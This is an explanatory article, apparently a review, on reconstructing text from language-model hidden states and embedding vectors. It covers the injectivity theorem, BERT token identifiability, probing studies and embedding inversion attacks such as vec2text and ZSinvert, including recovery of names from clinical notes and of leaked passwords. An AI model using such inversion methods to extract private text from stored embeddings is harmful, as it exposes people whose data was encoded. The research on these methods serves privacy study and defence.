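# Reconstructing input text from transformer hidden states, and the injectivity of language models

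## Hidden states, and what it means to recover text from them

The large language models behind today's chatbots are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of small pieces. For each piece, it computes a list of numbers, which it recomputes at each layer before producing any output. These lists are the network's hidden states. Recovering text from hidden states means working out the original text from these numbers.

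Recovering text from hidden states interests interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, because it bears on how much of its input a network still holds at a given depth. It also matters for privacy, because many systems store or transmit hidden states instead of the text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that text-generating transformers almost surely give different prompts different hidden states, where "almost surely" means with probability one over the random starting parameters, in exact arithmetic. People had often assumed that a transformer loses information along the way, which would make exact recovery impossible. How much the proof settles depends on which hidden states one has and what one means by recovery.

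### From a sentence to its hidden states

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the input text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. Google's BERT model has a vocabulary of 30,000 entries (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Nikolaou and colleagues give vocabulary sizes of about 32,000 for Mistral-7B and 128,000 for Llama-3.1-8B, two later open models. Suppose that each of the four words in the sentence "The cat sat down" is one token.

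The model has a table with one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry, and the row for "cat" is that token's embedding. In the smaller version of BERT, each row has 768 numbers. The row for "cat" is the same wherever the word appears, so BERT adds a second learned vector that depends on the token's position. It also adds a third that marks which of two text segments the token belongs to. The result is one vector for each of the four tokens.

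Then come the layers, twelve of them in this version of BERT. Each has an attention block and a feed-forward block. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set it out, attention computes for each position a weighted sum of vectors taken from the positions it has access to. The weights come from a softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers with a total of one. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Both blocks add their result to the vector already there, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) has the whole update in one line:

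vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + feed-forward output

If each hidden state had two numbers instead of 768, the one for "cat" might enter a layer as (0.2, −1.0). If attention adds (0.1, 0.3) and the feed-forward block adds (−0.4, 0.0), the hidden state leaves the layer as (−0.1, −0.7).

A hidden state, also called an "activation" or "representation", is the running vector for one position after a given layer. The hidden-state matrix of a layer contains the hidden states of all positions, one per row. For the example sentence in BERT, it has four rows of 768 numbers, or 3,072 in all, leaving aside the special markers that BERT adds to every input.

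The additions give some reason to expect that the input survives. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat the running vector as a channel to which all layers write, and note that whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. They also report hints that some parts of a network do remove information, apparently to free up room, so the input is not guaranteed to survive.

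After the last layer, a model that generates text multiplies the final vector by another matrix to get a score for each vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

### Encoders and decoders

Transformers differ in which positions each position can attend to. In an encoder, such as BERT, every position can attend to every other. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT by hiding 15% of the tokens in a text and having it predict them from the words on both sides. In a causal decoder, such as a GPT model, each position can attend only to itself and the positions before it. Decoders are trained to predict the next token, and they could copy it if they could attend to later positions.

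Changing "down" to "up" in the example sentence will generally change all four hidden states in BERT, from the first layer on. In a decoder it changes only the fourth, because each hidden state depends only on the tokens up to and including its own position. So only the final state, called the last-token state, depends on the whole prompt. The model computes its next-token probabilities from this state.

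An encoder has no position that is special in this way. BERT places a marker at the start of every input and uses the marker's final hidden state as a summary for classification tasks. Other encoders are trained to produce a sentence embedding, a single vector for a whole text, so that texts with similar meanings tend to have nearby vectors. Search engines rely on these embeddings because comparing two vectors takes little computation. The vector's length is fixed regardless of the text's length. In the set-up used in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026), OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small returns 1,536 numbers for either a sentence or a page.

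### Injective, invertible, preimage

A function is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. Squaring is not injective on the integers, because 2 and −2 both give 4, but it is injective on the set {1, 2, 3}, where the outputs are 1, 4 and 9. Two different inputs with the same output are called a collision. In a language model, a collision is a pair of different prompts with exactly the same hidden state.

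The preimage of an output is the set of all inputs that produce it. For squaring on the integers, the preimage of 4 is {2, −2}. If the inputs are limited to 1, 2 and 3, it is {2}. The preimage of 5 is empty in both cases. A preimage can also allow for a tolerance. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 3 and the output is known to be within 3 of 4, the preimage is {1, 2}, since the squares of 1 and 2 are both in that range. The function is still injective on these inputs, but the approximate output no longer determines the input.

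In mathematics, a function is strictly invertible if each output comes from a single input and every element of the target set is an output. Papers on language models use "invertible" more loosely, requiring only the first condition, as does the title of the Nikolaou paper. By this looser definition, every injective function is invertible.

Transformers consist largely of parts that are not injective. The simplest example is layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean from each of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned rescaling. The vectors (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) therefore give the same output. Many current models normalise only the copy of the running vector that goes into each block, so the running vector keeps what the copy loses, but what a block adds could still happen to cancel a difference between two inputs. If a transformer could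 receive any vector as input, there would be good reason to expect collisions.

A language model only receives prompts, and with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length, the number of possible prompts is finite. A vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 10^18 prompts of exactly four tokens, but their hidden states are isolated points in a continuous space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) gives the general counting argument that this space has enough room for every prompt, so any collisions must come from the geometry of the map. Having enough room doesn't prove that the map is injective. Squaring, for example, isn't injective on the finite set {−2, 1, 2}, because it sends both −2 and 2 to 4. The injectivity theorem addresses whether the points stay distinct in a trained decoder.

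The theorem is about the function from a prompt to a vector of real numbers, which is easy to confuse with the function from a prompt to an answer. *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, describes thousands of people posting screenshots of ChatGPT as supposed refutations when the paper came out. Many different prompts do lead to the same answer, such as questions that end by asking for a yes or a no. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because two vectors can differ while the most probable next word is the same for both.

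### Four things one may hold

Attempts at recovery differ first of all in what the person doing the recovering has in hand.

- One hidden state, with the aim of finding the token at its own position. For the example, this means taking the vector for the second position after, say, layer six and asking whether it still points to "cat". Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, asked this of BERT. Their test is a modest one: after a learned mapping, the nearest neighbour of the hidden state among the input vectors of the same sentence has to be the right token.
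- One vector for a whole text. This can be a sentence embedding, the target of the vec2text method of Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, which Elaasar and Lopes have since turned on current commercial embedding models. The last-token state of a decoder is also a single vector that depends on everything in the prompt.
- The hidden-state matrix, which has a row for every position at some layer. Nikolaou and colleagues start from this when they reconstruct prompts exactly, and they mention leaked caches and shared computing pipelines as ways in which an outsider might come to hold it.
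- The output probabilities, one for each vocabulary entry. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) is a study of prompt recovery from the probabilities for a single next token, and Nazir, Finlayson and Morris (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use the probabilities from several successive steps of generation.

In a decoder, the hidden-state matrix at any earlier layer determines the final last-token state, which in turn determines the output probabilities. Two prompts with the same matrix at an earlier layer therefore have the same final last-token state, so if every prompt has a different final last-token state, the earlier matrices must all differ too. Differences do not necessarily carry forward in the same way, because different last-token states could in principle produce the same probabilities. A proof about hidden states therefore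 does not automatically apply to the outputs a user sees.

Earlier work did something similar with images. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, and Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, reconstructed recognisable but inexact images from the activations of image-classification networks.

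### Present, computable, used

"Can the text be recovered?" runs together three questions that have different answers.

One question is whether the hidden states contain enough information to identify the input. They do if the function from inputs to hidden states is injective, meaning that no two inputs produce the same hidden states. This is a property of the function, and it holds or fails whether or not anyone has a method for recovering the text.

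Another question is whether someone can compute the text in practice. Suppose a person has the last-token state of a four-token prompt and the model's weights (white-box access). In exact arithmetic, they could run every possible prompt and see which one matches. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and a machine that runs a million prompts a second, this would take about 33,000 years. Nikolaou and colleagues say their theorem makes recovery from the last state alone possible in principle, and they leave an efficient algorithm for it to future work. With the whole hidden-state matrix of a decoder, one can find the first token by itself, then the next, and so on, which takes at most 128,000 trials for the same prompt.

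The difficulty of recovering text also depends on what counts as success. Exact recovery means recovering every token of the input, in order. A method that fails at this may still recover the names in the input or produce a text with a similar meaning, which may be enough to harm someone whose medical notes have leaked.

The model may not use all the information that can be recovered from a hidden state. A later layer computes weighted sums of the hidden state's entries, and the weights on some entries, or on some combinations of them, may be zero. For example, if the hidden state is (3, 7) and every later layer gives the second entry weight zero, the 7 can be recovered but has no effect on the output.

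Presence in the injective sense is also a very weak condition, since it covers everything that follows from the text, including things nobody has worked out. If a prompt contains a 200-digit product of two primes, a hidden state that determines the prompt also determines the primes, but this is no evidence that the model has factored the number. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to read properties off hidden states. Nikolaou and colleagues write that when a probe fails, the cause is not missing information. Given the theorem, they are right that the information is present in the injective sense, but the property may not exist in the hidden state in any form that a probe, or the next layer, could pick up.

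Brunner and colleagues found that BERT's attention weights can contain patterns that don't affect the output. Each attention head works with vectors of 64 numbers, and they proved that for inputs longer than about 64 tokens, infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. They then split the observed weights into a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't. Earlier researchers had noticed that heads in the middle layers put a lot of weight on the marker that separates two pieces of text. That peak was absent from the part that affects the output.

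## Matching each hidden state in BERT to its input word

Researchers who draw attention as lines between words, or who train a probe on a hidden state and report the result as a fact about the word, assume that the hidden state at the position of "cat" still represents "cat" several layers up. Brunner and colleagues found this assumption in more than a dozen papers, including those that introduced the transformer and BERT, and found no clear validation of it in any. They tested it on the smaller version of BERT in the same paper as their attention result, which was a preprint in 2019 and appeared at ICLR in 2020.

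### The lookup

The test handles one hidden state at a time. For the second position of "The cat sat down" after layer 6, it goes like this:

1. Take the hidden state at that position, a list of 768 numbers.
2. Apply a function g that turns it into another list of 768 numbers, meant to resemble the vector that entered the first layer at the same position.
3. Compare the result with the four input vectors of the sentence and pick the nearest.
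4. Count a hit if the nearest is the input vector of the second position.

In symbols, a hit at position i and layer l means that

NN(gₗ(eᵢˡ)) = xᵢ

where eᵢˡ is the hidden state, gₗ is the function for that layer, NN picks the nearest neighbour among the input vectors of the same sentence, and xᵢ is the correct input vector. The share of hits is the token identifiability rate. The input vector xᵢ includes the position and segment vectors as well as the word's embedding.

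Brunner and colleagues tried three versions of g. The simplest leaves the hidden state unchanged. The second is a linear map, which multiplies the hidden state by a 768 × 768 matrix. The third is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. They trained a separate linear map and MLP for each BERT layer. They used two distance measures, both for the lookup and as the quantity to minimise in training. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between them, not on their lengths.

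The data came from the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC), which contains pairs of sentences, some of them paraphrases. Its development set has 408 pairs and 21,723 tokens. The paper gives an average of 58 tokens per pair, though these totals imply about 53. In each of ten rounds of cross-validation, Brunner and colleagues trained on 70% of the pairs, used 15% to decide when to stop training, and measured the rate on the remaining 15%. No sentence appeared in more than one of the three parts.

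### What the maps recovered

Without a map, BERT's hidden states stay close to their own input vectors up to layer 4, and then the identifiability rate falls roughly linearly. A trained map recovers most of the loss. At layer 12, the last layer, the linear map with cosine distance matched 93% of tokens to the right input vector.

The MLP did about as well as the linear map when both used cosine distance, so a single matrix multiplication can extract the information that identifies the token. Euclidean distance gave lower rates, and the MLP trained with it reached 82% at layer 11. Brunner and colleagues conjecture from this that BERT stores most of a token's identity in the direction of the hidden state and less in its length. More data would probably not have helped the Euclidean version much, since it had already reached 80% with four-fifths of the training set.

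They also applied maps to layers on which they had not trained them. A map trained on layer 1 had a success rate below 70% at layers 11 and 12. A map trained on layer 12 had a success rate of 94% on its own layer, and the rate rose almost steadily as they applied it to earlier layers. Possibly, later layers keep the signal from early layers and add other information to it. Training on layer 12 would then teach a map to ignore the added information, so the map would also work on layers without it, but training on layer 1 would not teach this.

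The last layer was an exception, where even the map from layer 11 abruptly lost accuracy. Brunner and colleagues suspect the cause is BERT's second training task, judging whether one sentence followed another in the original text. That task uses only the start marker's final hidden state, so it does not train the other positions to stay recognisable. To check, they fine-tuned BERT on two classification tasks that also use only the marker. The Euclidean lookup from the last layer to the one before it then got clearly worse, but the cosine lookup hardly changed, so the explanation holds better for the length of the vectors than for their direction.

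Another set of maps was trained to recover the input vectors of a token's neighbours, up to three positions to the left or right, from the token's hidden state. The recovery rates were much lower than for the token itself, and they fell with distance and depth. The hidden state therefore contains some information that a lookup can use to identify the neighbours, but far less than it contains about the token itself.

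### A small share of the vector

Brunner and colleagues used a method they call Hidden Token Attribution to test whether the hidden state at layer 12 is mostly the original word with some context mixed in, as the 93% figure might suggest. Their results did not support this.

The method asks how much a hidden state would change if one nudged each input vector slightly. For the hidden state at position j, the contribution of the input at position i is

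cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼˡ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼˡ/∂xₖ‖

The numerator is the size of the derivative with respect to input i, and the denominator is the sum of these sizes over all inputs k. The contributions to any one hidden state therefore sum to one.

The median contribution of a token to its own hidden state was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. The rest came from other tokens, mostly nearby ones, although distant tokens contributed more in the deeper layers. Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs contributed a larger share of their own hidden states than determiners and prepositions did.

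The typical token's 10.7% share is about six times the 1.7% it would have if all 58 tokens contributed equally. A token is also usually the largest single contributor to its own hidden state. This was true of every token in the first three layers, but some other token contributed more in 18% of cases by layer 6 and in 30% in the last two layers. The lookup at layer 12 failed for only 7% of tokens, so for at least 23% of tokens it found the right one even though another token had more influence on the hidden state.

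A toy example shows how that can happen. Suppose input vectors have two numbers, "cat" is (0, 1) and "sat" is (0, 2). Over twelve layers, the context adds large amounts to the first number and the second shrinks to a tenth, giving hidden states of (9, 0.1) for "cat" and (7, 0.2) for "sat". Looking up the nearest input vector without a map gives "cat" for both, because 0.1 and 0.2 are both closer to 1 than to 2. A linear map that multiplies the first number by zero and the second by ten restores (0, 1) and (0, 2) exactly. The map can recover the word, even though the word accounts for very little of either hidden state, because the word has its own direction.

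In BERT the separation is less clean, and the attribution numbers have two limits. They come from derivatives, which describe the effect of a very small change to an input vector, and the network may respond quite differently to a large change such as replacing "cat" with "dog". The method also measures every kind of influence, so a word can score highly because, for instance, its grammatical role strongly affects a hidden state, even if the state retains little trace of which word it was. How much a word contributes to a hidden state is not a good estimate of how well the word can be identified from it, or vice versa.

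### What the 93% counts

The lookup chooses only among the words of the input sentence. With 58 candidates, random guessing succeeds 1.7% of the time, so 93% is far above chance. But BERT's full vocabulary is more than 500 times as large. Within one sentence, the mapped vector only has to be nearer to "said" than to words such as "pie" and "business", whereas a search over the whole vocabulary would also include "stated", "told" and "says". The test is enough to answer Brunner and colleagues' question of whether one may associate the hidden state with the word at its position, but it doesn't reconstruct unknown text, because the candidates come from the sentence itself.

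At an error rate of 7% per token, the lookup makes about four mistakes in an example of 58 tokens. If the mistakes were independent, it would get every token right in roughly 2% of such examples.

The position vector is a subtler problem, because it is part of the target and differs at every position. A hidden state that had lost all information about its word but kept a clear record of its position could therefore be matched correctly every time. Brunner and colleagues reply that, according to earlier work by Lin, Tan and Frank, BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3, while tokens stay identifiable through all twelve layers. This makes it unlikely that position alone explains the matches. But some positional information may remain, and even a rough record of position could decide between two similar candidates.

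Their neighbour experiment, though they don't use it this way, gives a better reason to doubt that the maps rely mainly on position. If the maps did, finding the next token should have been nearly as easy as finding the token itself, because position 8 always follows position 7. A linear map can in principle turn each position vector into the next one, since there are at most 92 of them in 768 dimensions. The maps found neighbouring tokens much less often than the token itself, so they were probably using something specific to the word.

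Position also makes the test harder in one respect. The examples are pairs of similar sentences, and in the one the paper prints, "pie", "business", "fit" and "strategy" each occur twice. The paper counts matching the first "pie" to the second as a miss, because their input vectors differ. To tell the copies apart, the map needs some information about position or about which sentence the word is in. The 93% therefore reflects both how well the map recognises words and how well it locates them. The paper reports no run without the position vector, which would separate the two.

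### The same question over the whole vocabulary

*InvBERT* (Kugler, Münker and colleagues, 2021) removed both difficulties for BERT. The study was motivated by literary scholars' wish to publish the hidden states of copyrighted books for others to analyse, which is only safe if nobody can recover the books from them. Kugler and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which of the 30,522 vocabulary entries had produced each of BERT's output vectors. The classifier chooses among all entries, and its target is the entry's number, which contains no position vector. The study also used a stricter measure, the share of sentences with every token correct.

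With enough training data, the results were much stronger than one would expect from the 93%. The data were fan fiction and out-of-copyright books. On action stories, a classifier trained on 5.9 million lines reconstructed 99.3% of test sentences without error. The figure was 97.7% with about 590,000 lines, 79.0% with about 59,000, and 21.8% with about 5,900. On the more varied collection of older books, it fell from 97.4% with all the training data to 4.2% with a thousandth of it. A classifier trained only on the action stories still reconstructed 86.9% of sentences from the older books.

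The classifier does worse with less data because it needs examples of every vocabulary entry it is to recognise, and a few thousand lines will not contain most of them. Brunner and colleagues trained on only about 15,000 tokens, but their map predicts a vector, so it can land near the input vector of a word that never occurred in training. Neither design is a fair substitute for the other, but together their results make it hard to maintain that a word's identity fades out of BERT by the last layer. Most of it is still there, and how much one can recover depends heavily on the amount of training data.

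### Later models

The BERT results are dated. The model is from 2018 and has 110 million parameters, while most later measurements are of decoders with billions. In a decoder, the hidden state at each position has to help predict the next token, so there is less reason for it to stay similar to the current token.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 encoders and decoders, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, to predict a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", which is easier than predicting the exact token. The linear probes were right 80 to 100% of the time in early layers and less often in deeper ones. Accuracy declined most steeply in encoders and least in large decoders. This seems to conflict with *InvBERT*, but a classifier trained on millions of lines can find information that a linear probe trained on a modest collection of annotated sentences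 will miss. Across languages, accuracy fell most in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25. Turkish words take many endings, so many forms are rare, and rare words accounted for most of the errors.

As a check, they gave each word form a random label and trained identical probes to predict the labels. For base forms, accuracy was about as high on the random labels as on the real ones, so they concluded that the early results come mostly from surface correlations. This is a problem for showing that a model groups "walk" with "walked", but it matters less for recovering text. A probe can learn a random label for each word form only if the hidden states let it tell the forms apart, which is what recovery requires.

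Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to predict the current token, the previous three and the next one. They used 428,000 tokens of varied text, and the probes covered each model's full vocabulary (32,000 and 128,000 entries, respectively). On ordinary text, accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually through the layers, while accuracy for the next token rose.

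The probes did much worse than average at the last token of a name or of a word that the tokeniser had split, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars". Within the first few layers, they could no longer recover either the current token or the preceding ones. The drop was much smaller at the first and middle tokens of such names. Feucht and colleagues checked that it did not come from a shortage of names in the training data. They think that the model is replacing the separate pieces with a representation of the whole, since "Star" and "Wars" separately say little about the film. If so, names are among the hardest text to recover with a linear probe, although they are often what someone trying to recover a text most wants.

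Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) repeated the BERT experiment more closely in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. For each layer, they trained a linear map plus a constant and compared its output with the model's embedding of every vocabulary entry, using cosine similarity. These embeddings don't include a position vector, so the match can't rely on position. They used versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and two models built to produce embeddings. They trained the maps on up to 3,000 passages of 50 tokens, about ten times as much text as Brunner and colleagues had.

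Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, lowest around the middle of the network, partly recovered after that, and fell again near the end, whereas BERT's declined steadily. One of the embedding models showed a similar dip even though, like BERT, it lets every position attend to every other, so the direction of attention can't be the whole explanation. Rizwan and colleagues found that performance on several tests of meaning also dipped in the middle layers, so those layers don't seem to lose wording because they represent meaning better. They caution that their probes show what can be recovered from a layer but don't establish how the model works.

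The lookup with no learned map, which did well on the first four layers of BERT, does poorly on the late layers of decoders. In *Information Leakage from Embedding in Large Language Models*, Wan, Cheng and colleagues (2024) matched each hidden state to the closest entry in the model's embedding table. They scored the recovered text from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the original words. The score was 26 at layer 30 of 32 in Llama2-7B and 40 at the last layer of ChatGLM-6B. A trained network that first mapped the whole sequence of hidden states back towards the input embeddings raised the scores to 66 and 75.

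A low score in any of these tests depends on the test as well as the hidden state. In a decoder, the token-by-token search of Nikolaou and colleagues can recover the exact prompt even if a linear map can't identify the tokens. That search has no direct counterpart in BERT, where each hidden state depends on the whole input, so the first word can't be checked before the others are in place. A search would have to try complete sentences. Kugler and colleagues put the number of candidates for 15 tokens at about 2 × 10^67, which is why they trained a classifier instead. The injectivity theorem doesn't cover BERT either.

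## Recovering a sentence from its embedding vector

The methods for BERT used one vector per token, but a sentence embedding is a single vector for the whole text. Many encoders compute it by averaging the last layer's hidden states over all positions and scaling the result to length one. No part of the resulting vector corresponds to a single word, so one cannot look up the words individually. Recovering the text requires generating a complete candidate and checking whether its embedding matches the given vector.

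An embedding vector has enough room to store a short text. Writing down 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 480 bits, and a vector of 768 32-bit numbers has room for more than 24,000. Recovering the text is difficult partly because texts of similar meaning get nearby vectors, so two wordings of the same thing may be hard to tell apart. The search is also large, since there are about 10^144 possible texts of 32 tokens. The token-by-token search that works on a decoder does not help here, because every word affects the one vector, and one can only roughly test a guess at the first word until the rest is in place.

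### Early attempts

In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020), Song and Raghunathan recovered over half of the input words from sentence embeddings as an unordered "bag of words", according to *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025). Li, Xu and Song (2023) then treated the task as text generation. Their generative embedding inversion attack (GEIA) puts the embedding in place of a language model's first token and trains the model to continue with the original sentence.

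Morris and colleagues later tested versions of both methods on 32-token Wikipedia passages, embedded with GTR-base, a text-search encoder that returns 768 numbers. On token F1, which ignores order and is 100 when two texts have all their tokens in common, the bag-of-words method scored 51 and the GEIA-style decoder 47. On BLEU, a score out of 100 for shared runs of up to four words, they scored 0.3 and 1.0 respectively. Neither method reproduced any passage exactly. The original papers used other encoders and data, so these scores may be unfair to the methods.

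### Vec2text

Morris and colleagues assume an attacker who holds the target vector e and can run the encoder φ on any text, for instance through a public interface. The attacker doesn't need the encoder's weights. The aim is to find

x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

which is the text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the target. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Vec2text approaches this in a loop:

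1. An inverter, which is a fine-tuned version of Google's T5-base language model, turns e into a first draft of the text.
2. The attacker runs the draft through the encoder and gets its embedding, ê.
3. A second T5-base model, the corrector, receives e, ê, the difference e − ê and the draft itself, and outputs a revised draft.
4. The attacker embeds the revised draft and goes back to step 3, for up to 50 rounds.

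T5 takes a sequence of token vectors as input, so a small network expands each of the three embedding vectors into 16 vectors of the right size. With a 32-token draft, the corrector's input is 48 vectors for the embeddings and 32 for the draft.

The difference e − ê shows the corrector the direction of the draft's error in embedding space. If embeddings had two numbers, the target might be (0.6, 0.8) and the draft's embedding (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity would be 0.96 and the difference (−0.2, 0.2). No single word corresponds to such a difference, but the corrector has learned which edits tend to reduce which differences by training on millions of drafts paired with the true text.

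In one of the examples that Morris and colleagues print, the text is a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German artist. The drafts changed like this:

| Draft | Birth date | Birthplace | Description | Cosine similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | an artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | b. 18 August 1954 | Egeland | a German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | a German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
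| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | a German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The first draft already had the right name. The second draft produced most of the gain in similarity by correcting the year and the profession. Correcting the day, the birthplace and a comma together added about the last 0.01. Exact reconstruction therefore depends on very small differences between vectors, which matters for the defences below.

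The corrector trains on a single correction, from the inverter's first draft to the true text, but it still works when applied repeatedly. Morris and colleagues think this is because first drafts in the training data range from poor to nearly right, so later drafts resemble ones it trained on.

After 50 rounds, the corrector got 52.0% of 32-token passages exactly right when it received the embedding of each draft, and 4.2% when it did not. The first draft made little difference, since starting from random tokens gave 50.0% after 20 rounds, against 51.6% when starting from the inverter's draft. Nearly all of the exact recovery therefore comes from repeatedly embedding the draft and using the result to correct it.

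Beam search extends this loop by keeping several drafts at a time instead of one. With a beam width of b, the corrector proposes b revisions of each of the b current drafts. The attacker embeds all b × b revisions and keeps the b whose embeddings are closest to the target for the next round. Morris and colleagues tried widths up to eight.

Both training and recovery require queries to the encoder. The inverter for GTR-base needed embeddings of 5 million passages, and training the corrector also requires embeddings of the first drafts. At OpenAI's 2023 prices, embedding 5 million texts of 70 tokens each cost $35. The slowest model took two days to train on four GPUs. Recovering one text takes one query per round, or up to 64 per round with a beam width of eight, so at most about 3,200 over 50 rounds.

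### Scores by length

Morris and colleagues trained one inverter and corrector for GTR-base, on the Wikipedia passages. They trained two more pairs for OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 on passages from web pages, one for texts of up to 32 tokens and one for up to 128. These are the percentages of texts that they recovered exactly, with the token F1 of the best setting:

| Encoder and text | Average tokens | Inverter alone | 50 rounds | 50 rounds with beam search | Token F1 with beam search |
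|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia | 32 | 0 | 40.6 | 92.0 | 99 |
| ada-002, web passages | 31.8 | 0 | 14.8 | 60.9 | 96 |
| ada-002, web passages | 80.9 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 8.0 | 84 |

The often-quoted 92% comes from the top row, which has the shortest texts and the most search. In the two ada-002 rows, the exact rate falls from 61% at 32 tokens to 8% at 81 tokens. Longer texts have more places to go wrong, but that explains only part of the fall. If each token were as likely to be wrong at 81 tokens as at 32, the exact rate would be about 28%, so the error rate per token roughly doubled. Most of the words are still recovered at 81 tokens, as the F1 of 84 indicates.

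Morris and colleagues then tested collections that the models had not trained on. For Quora questions, which averaged 16 tokens, the reconstructions had a BLEU of 95.5, and 66% were exact. BLEU was 59.6 for web passages of 72 tokens and 14.5 for news articles cut at 128 tokens. They did not test beyond 128 tokens, although popular encoders accept thousands.

Their test on clinical notes matters most for privacy. The notes came from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records published without names, and other researchers had added invented ones. Morris and colleagues kept notes with at least one name, cut them to 32 tokens, embedded them with GTR-base, and ran the model trained on Wikipedia. It recovered 26% of the notes exactly and 89% of the full names, while the inverter alone recovered 11% of the full names. In one inexact reconstruction, a patient called Rhona Arntson became Rhona Arpson,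 but the text still described an infant on a breathing tube. General medical words such as "arrived" and "transferred" survived best, and specific terms such as "hypoxic" worst. Feucht and colleagues' linear probes recovered names poorly from inside decoders, but this model recovered full names more often than whole notes, so a low rate of exact recovery doesn't mean the names are protected.

Vec2text could in principle return a different text with the same embedding as the original. Song, Rush and Shmatikov had earlier constructed pairs of texts with similar embeddings and no words in common. Among 1,000 reconstructions, Morris and colleagues found very few with a high cosine similarity to the target and a low BLEU score. This result covers only texts that vec2text produces, so it provides little evidence about whether collisions exist among texts it never tries.

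### The reproduction

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) checked these results in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*. They used the models that Morris and colleagues had released, so they tested the reported scores but not the training procedure. They recovered 94.0% of 32-token passages exactly from GTR-base embeddings, compared with 92.0% in the original paper. For ada-002 at 81 tokens, they recovered 8.1%, compared with 8.0%. Without beam search, their GTR-base figure was 59.1% after 50 rounds. Morris and colleagues report 40.6% in one place and 52.0% in another for that setting, so the result without beam search is less certain than the result with it.

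The ada-002 result at 32 tokens fell from 60.9% to 4.8%. Morris and colleagues never released the model trained for that length, so Seputis and colleagues used the 128-token one. They measured BLEU over a range of lengths and found that each model did best at the length of its training texts. They have no clear explanation for the 128-token model's poor result at 32 tokens. Length alone can't be the reason, because the same model scored 95.1 BLEU on the 16-token Quora questions. A possible cause, which they don't discuss, is that a Quora question is a complete text, while a web passage cut at 32 tokens usually ends mid-sentence. A model built for longer passages would have had little training on such endings.

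On unfamiliar collections, the replication's scores were often lower than the originals. BLEU fell from 80.7 to 57.7 for short news items (Signal1M, 24 tokens) and from 22.8 to 8.6 for biomedical abstracts (BioASQ, 127 tokens), but rose from 44.9 to 54.8 for a collection of climate claims. From the logs in the original code repository, the replicators concluded that Morris and colleagues may have used several versions of the model and had tested as few as 90 texts for some collections. The replicators used 200 throughout. The out-of-domain scores are therefore rough, though in both studies long, specialised text was reconstructed poorly.

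The researchers also tried to recover passwords leaked from a web-hosting company in 2015, which have no meaning for an encoder to preserve. The ada-002 model recovered 36% of 1,000 easy passwords (such as "mafia4") exactly, 22% of medium ones and 4% of hard ones. The GTR-base model recovered none. The easy passwords averaged 3.5 tokens and the hard ones 11.2, so length may explain part of the difference. Seputis and colleagues suspect that the GTR model failed because it trained on less data, but they did not test this.

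### Without a trained inverter

An attacker must retrain both vec2text models for each new encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduces ZSinvert, which avoids this retraining by using an ordinary language model to propose text and the encoder to score it.

The attack by Zhang and colleagues starts from the prompt "tell me a story". The language model lists its 30 most likely next tokens, the attacker embeds each resulting fragment, and the search keeps up to 30 fragments whose embeddings are closest to the target vector. It extends these one token at a time, repeating the selection, until the text is full length. The language model's probabilities only determine which tokens are considered. In the next stage, the prompt asks for a sentence similar to the best text so far, and the search runs again. A correction model, fine-tuned once from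 a small open language model, then takes the candidates as input and predicts the original. Its output becomes the starting point for another pass. The correction model never receives the target vector, so it can work with encoders it has not trained on. Training it took ten minutes and used reconstructions of 400 texts from a single encoder, Contriever.

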